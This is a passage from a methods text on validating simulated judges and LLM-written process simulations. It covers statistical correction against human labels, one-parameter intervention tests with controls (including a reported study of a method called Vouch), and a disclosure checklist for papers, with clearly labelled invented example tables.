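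After a correction based on 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of those essays and found a false difference in 5% of the selections, the rate expected of a sound test. In a separate simulation with a kappa of 0.81, the same as in the supplier sample, the false-positive rate without correction was still about 37%.

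### Changing one parameter at a time

A sample of past orders can't show how the rule handles a parameter that never varied. If every past order had a 10-day deadline, a program that ignored the policy and always used 10 days would match every past choice. An intervention test changes one parameter in an order, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the choice changes as expected.

Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, found that programs written by language models to simulate business processes can reproduce past records and still be wrong about what would happen under different conditions. In the records of one loan office, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. One program read each applicant's time from the records but then ignored it and used one day for everybody. It therefore reproduced every recorded outcome,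 but its prediction for an applicant who finished in one second was a full day late.

The study covered 62 programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which answered questions about loans, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. The programs gave 277 wrong answers, 4.4% of the total. Accepting answers only from programs that exactly reproduced the recorded run still let through 207 of the wrong ones. Most of the 277 came from questions that changed how likely a case was to take each route, because those probabilities never varied in the records. For one question, the right answer was 207,014 seconds, but all six loan programs from one platform gave the recorded value of 47,253.

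The researchers' own method, Vouch, tests the same kind of change that the question asks about. To check a question about one applicant's time, for instance, it changes a second applicant's time. The second applicant's results should change, but nothing that happened earlier should. Vouch let through 5 wrong answers but rejected 430 of 6,075 correct ones. Simpler tests on randomly chosen kinds of change let through 205 wrong answers, so choosing the right kind of change to test mattered.

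Nearly all of Vouch's advantage over the history check came from one of the three platforms that produced the programs. Vouch also didn't help after the rules changed. When an office gained one worker, every program failed to reproduce the new records and Vouch rejected all the answers.

These programs simulate processes and don't rate options, but the same kind of test works for a simulated judge. Buyers and the live evaluator can take it too. The results below are invented.

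| Change to the order | Rule | Buyers | Live evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | B | B |
| Deadline cut from 10 days to 8 | A | A | A |
| Deadline extended from 10 days to 14 | B | B | B |
| B's defect rate raised from 2% to 4% | A | A | B |
| B's delivery time written as "9 d." | A | B | B |
| Note added that B is suspended | B | A | A |

The live evaluator gives defects too little weight by the buyers' standard. The rule's parser can't read "9 d.", and the rule has no field for suspensions. Extending the deadline to 14 days shouldn't change the choice of supplier, so this edit serves as a control. Without such controls, a judge that switched suppliers after any edit would look responsive.

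The researcher should write down the expected choices before running the test. Each buyer should see only one version of an order, since someone who sees both can easily spot what changed. The researcher should call a live evaluator several times per version, because its choices vary randomly. With the variation in the earlier example, where A came out ahead in 24% of runs, two single calls on an unchanged order would give different choices about 36% of the time.

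### What a paper should disclose

Readers can evaluate a result from a simulated judge only if they know how the judge works and where it came from. A short table can cover the essentials, as in this invented example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Code | The scoring rule, parser and tie-break, in the exact version behind each result |
| Author and date | A developer of the agent wrote the rule on 3 March, before seeing any test orders, and raised the defect penalty on 20 March after seeing 40 of them |
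| Fields read | Deadline, price, delivery time and defect rate; the rule ignores notes and reviews |
| Defaults | A missing deadline becomes 7 days, and a missing defect rate becomes the worst in the table |
| Language models | One wrote the queries and orders in the main test; the comparison of retrievers used none |

A paper should state who wrote the judge's rule and when, so that readers can tell whether the rule could have been fitted to the test cases and whether the same person wrote the reference choices, which would risk circular scoring. If a language model wrote the rule, the paper should name the model and include the prompt. It should also list the fields the rule reads, because no other facts could have affected a rating, and the defaults it uses for missing fields, which matter most when retrieval failed.

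If the paper reports a check against people, it should describe how the researcher drew the sample, who labelled it and how well the labellers agreed. Arawjo's checklist for studies with model judges adds the correction method and the effective number of labels.

The entry on language models is easy to overlook. If a template generated the queries and the scoring rule made the choice, no language model took part, and the paper should state that next to a result such as "the agent chose the right supplier in 92% of cases". Otherwise, readers may take the result as a finding about a language model.
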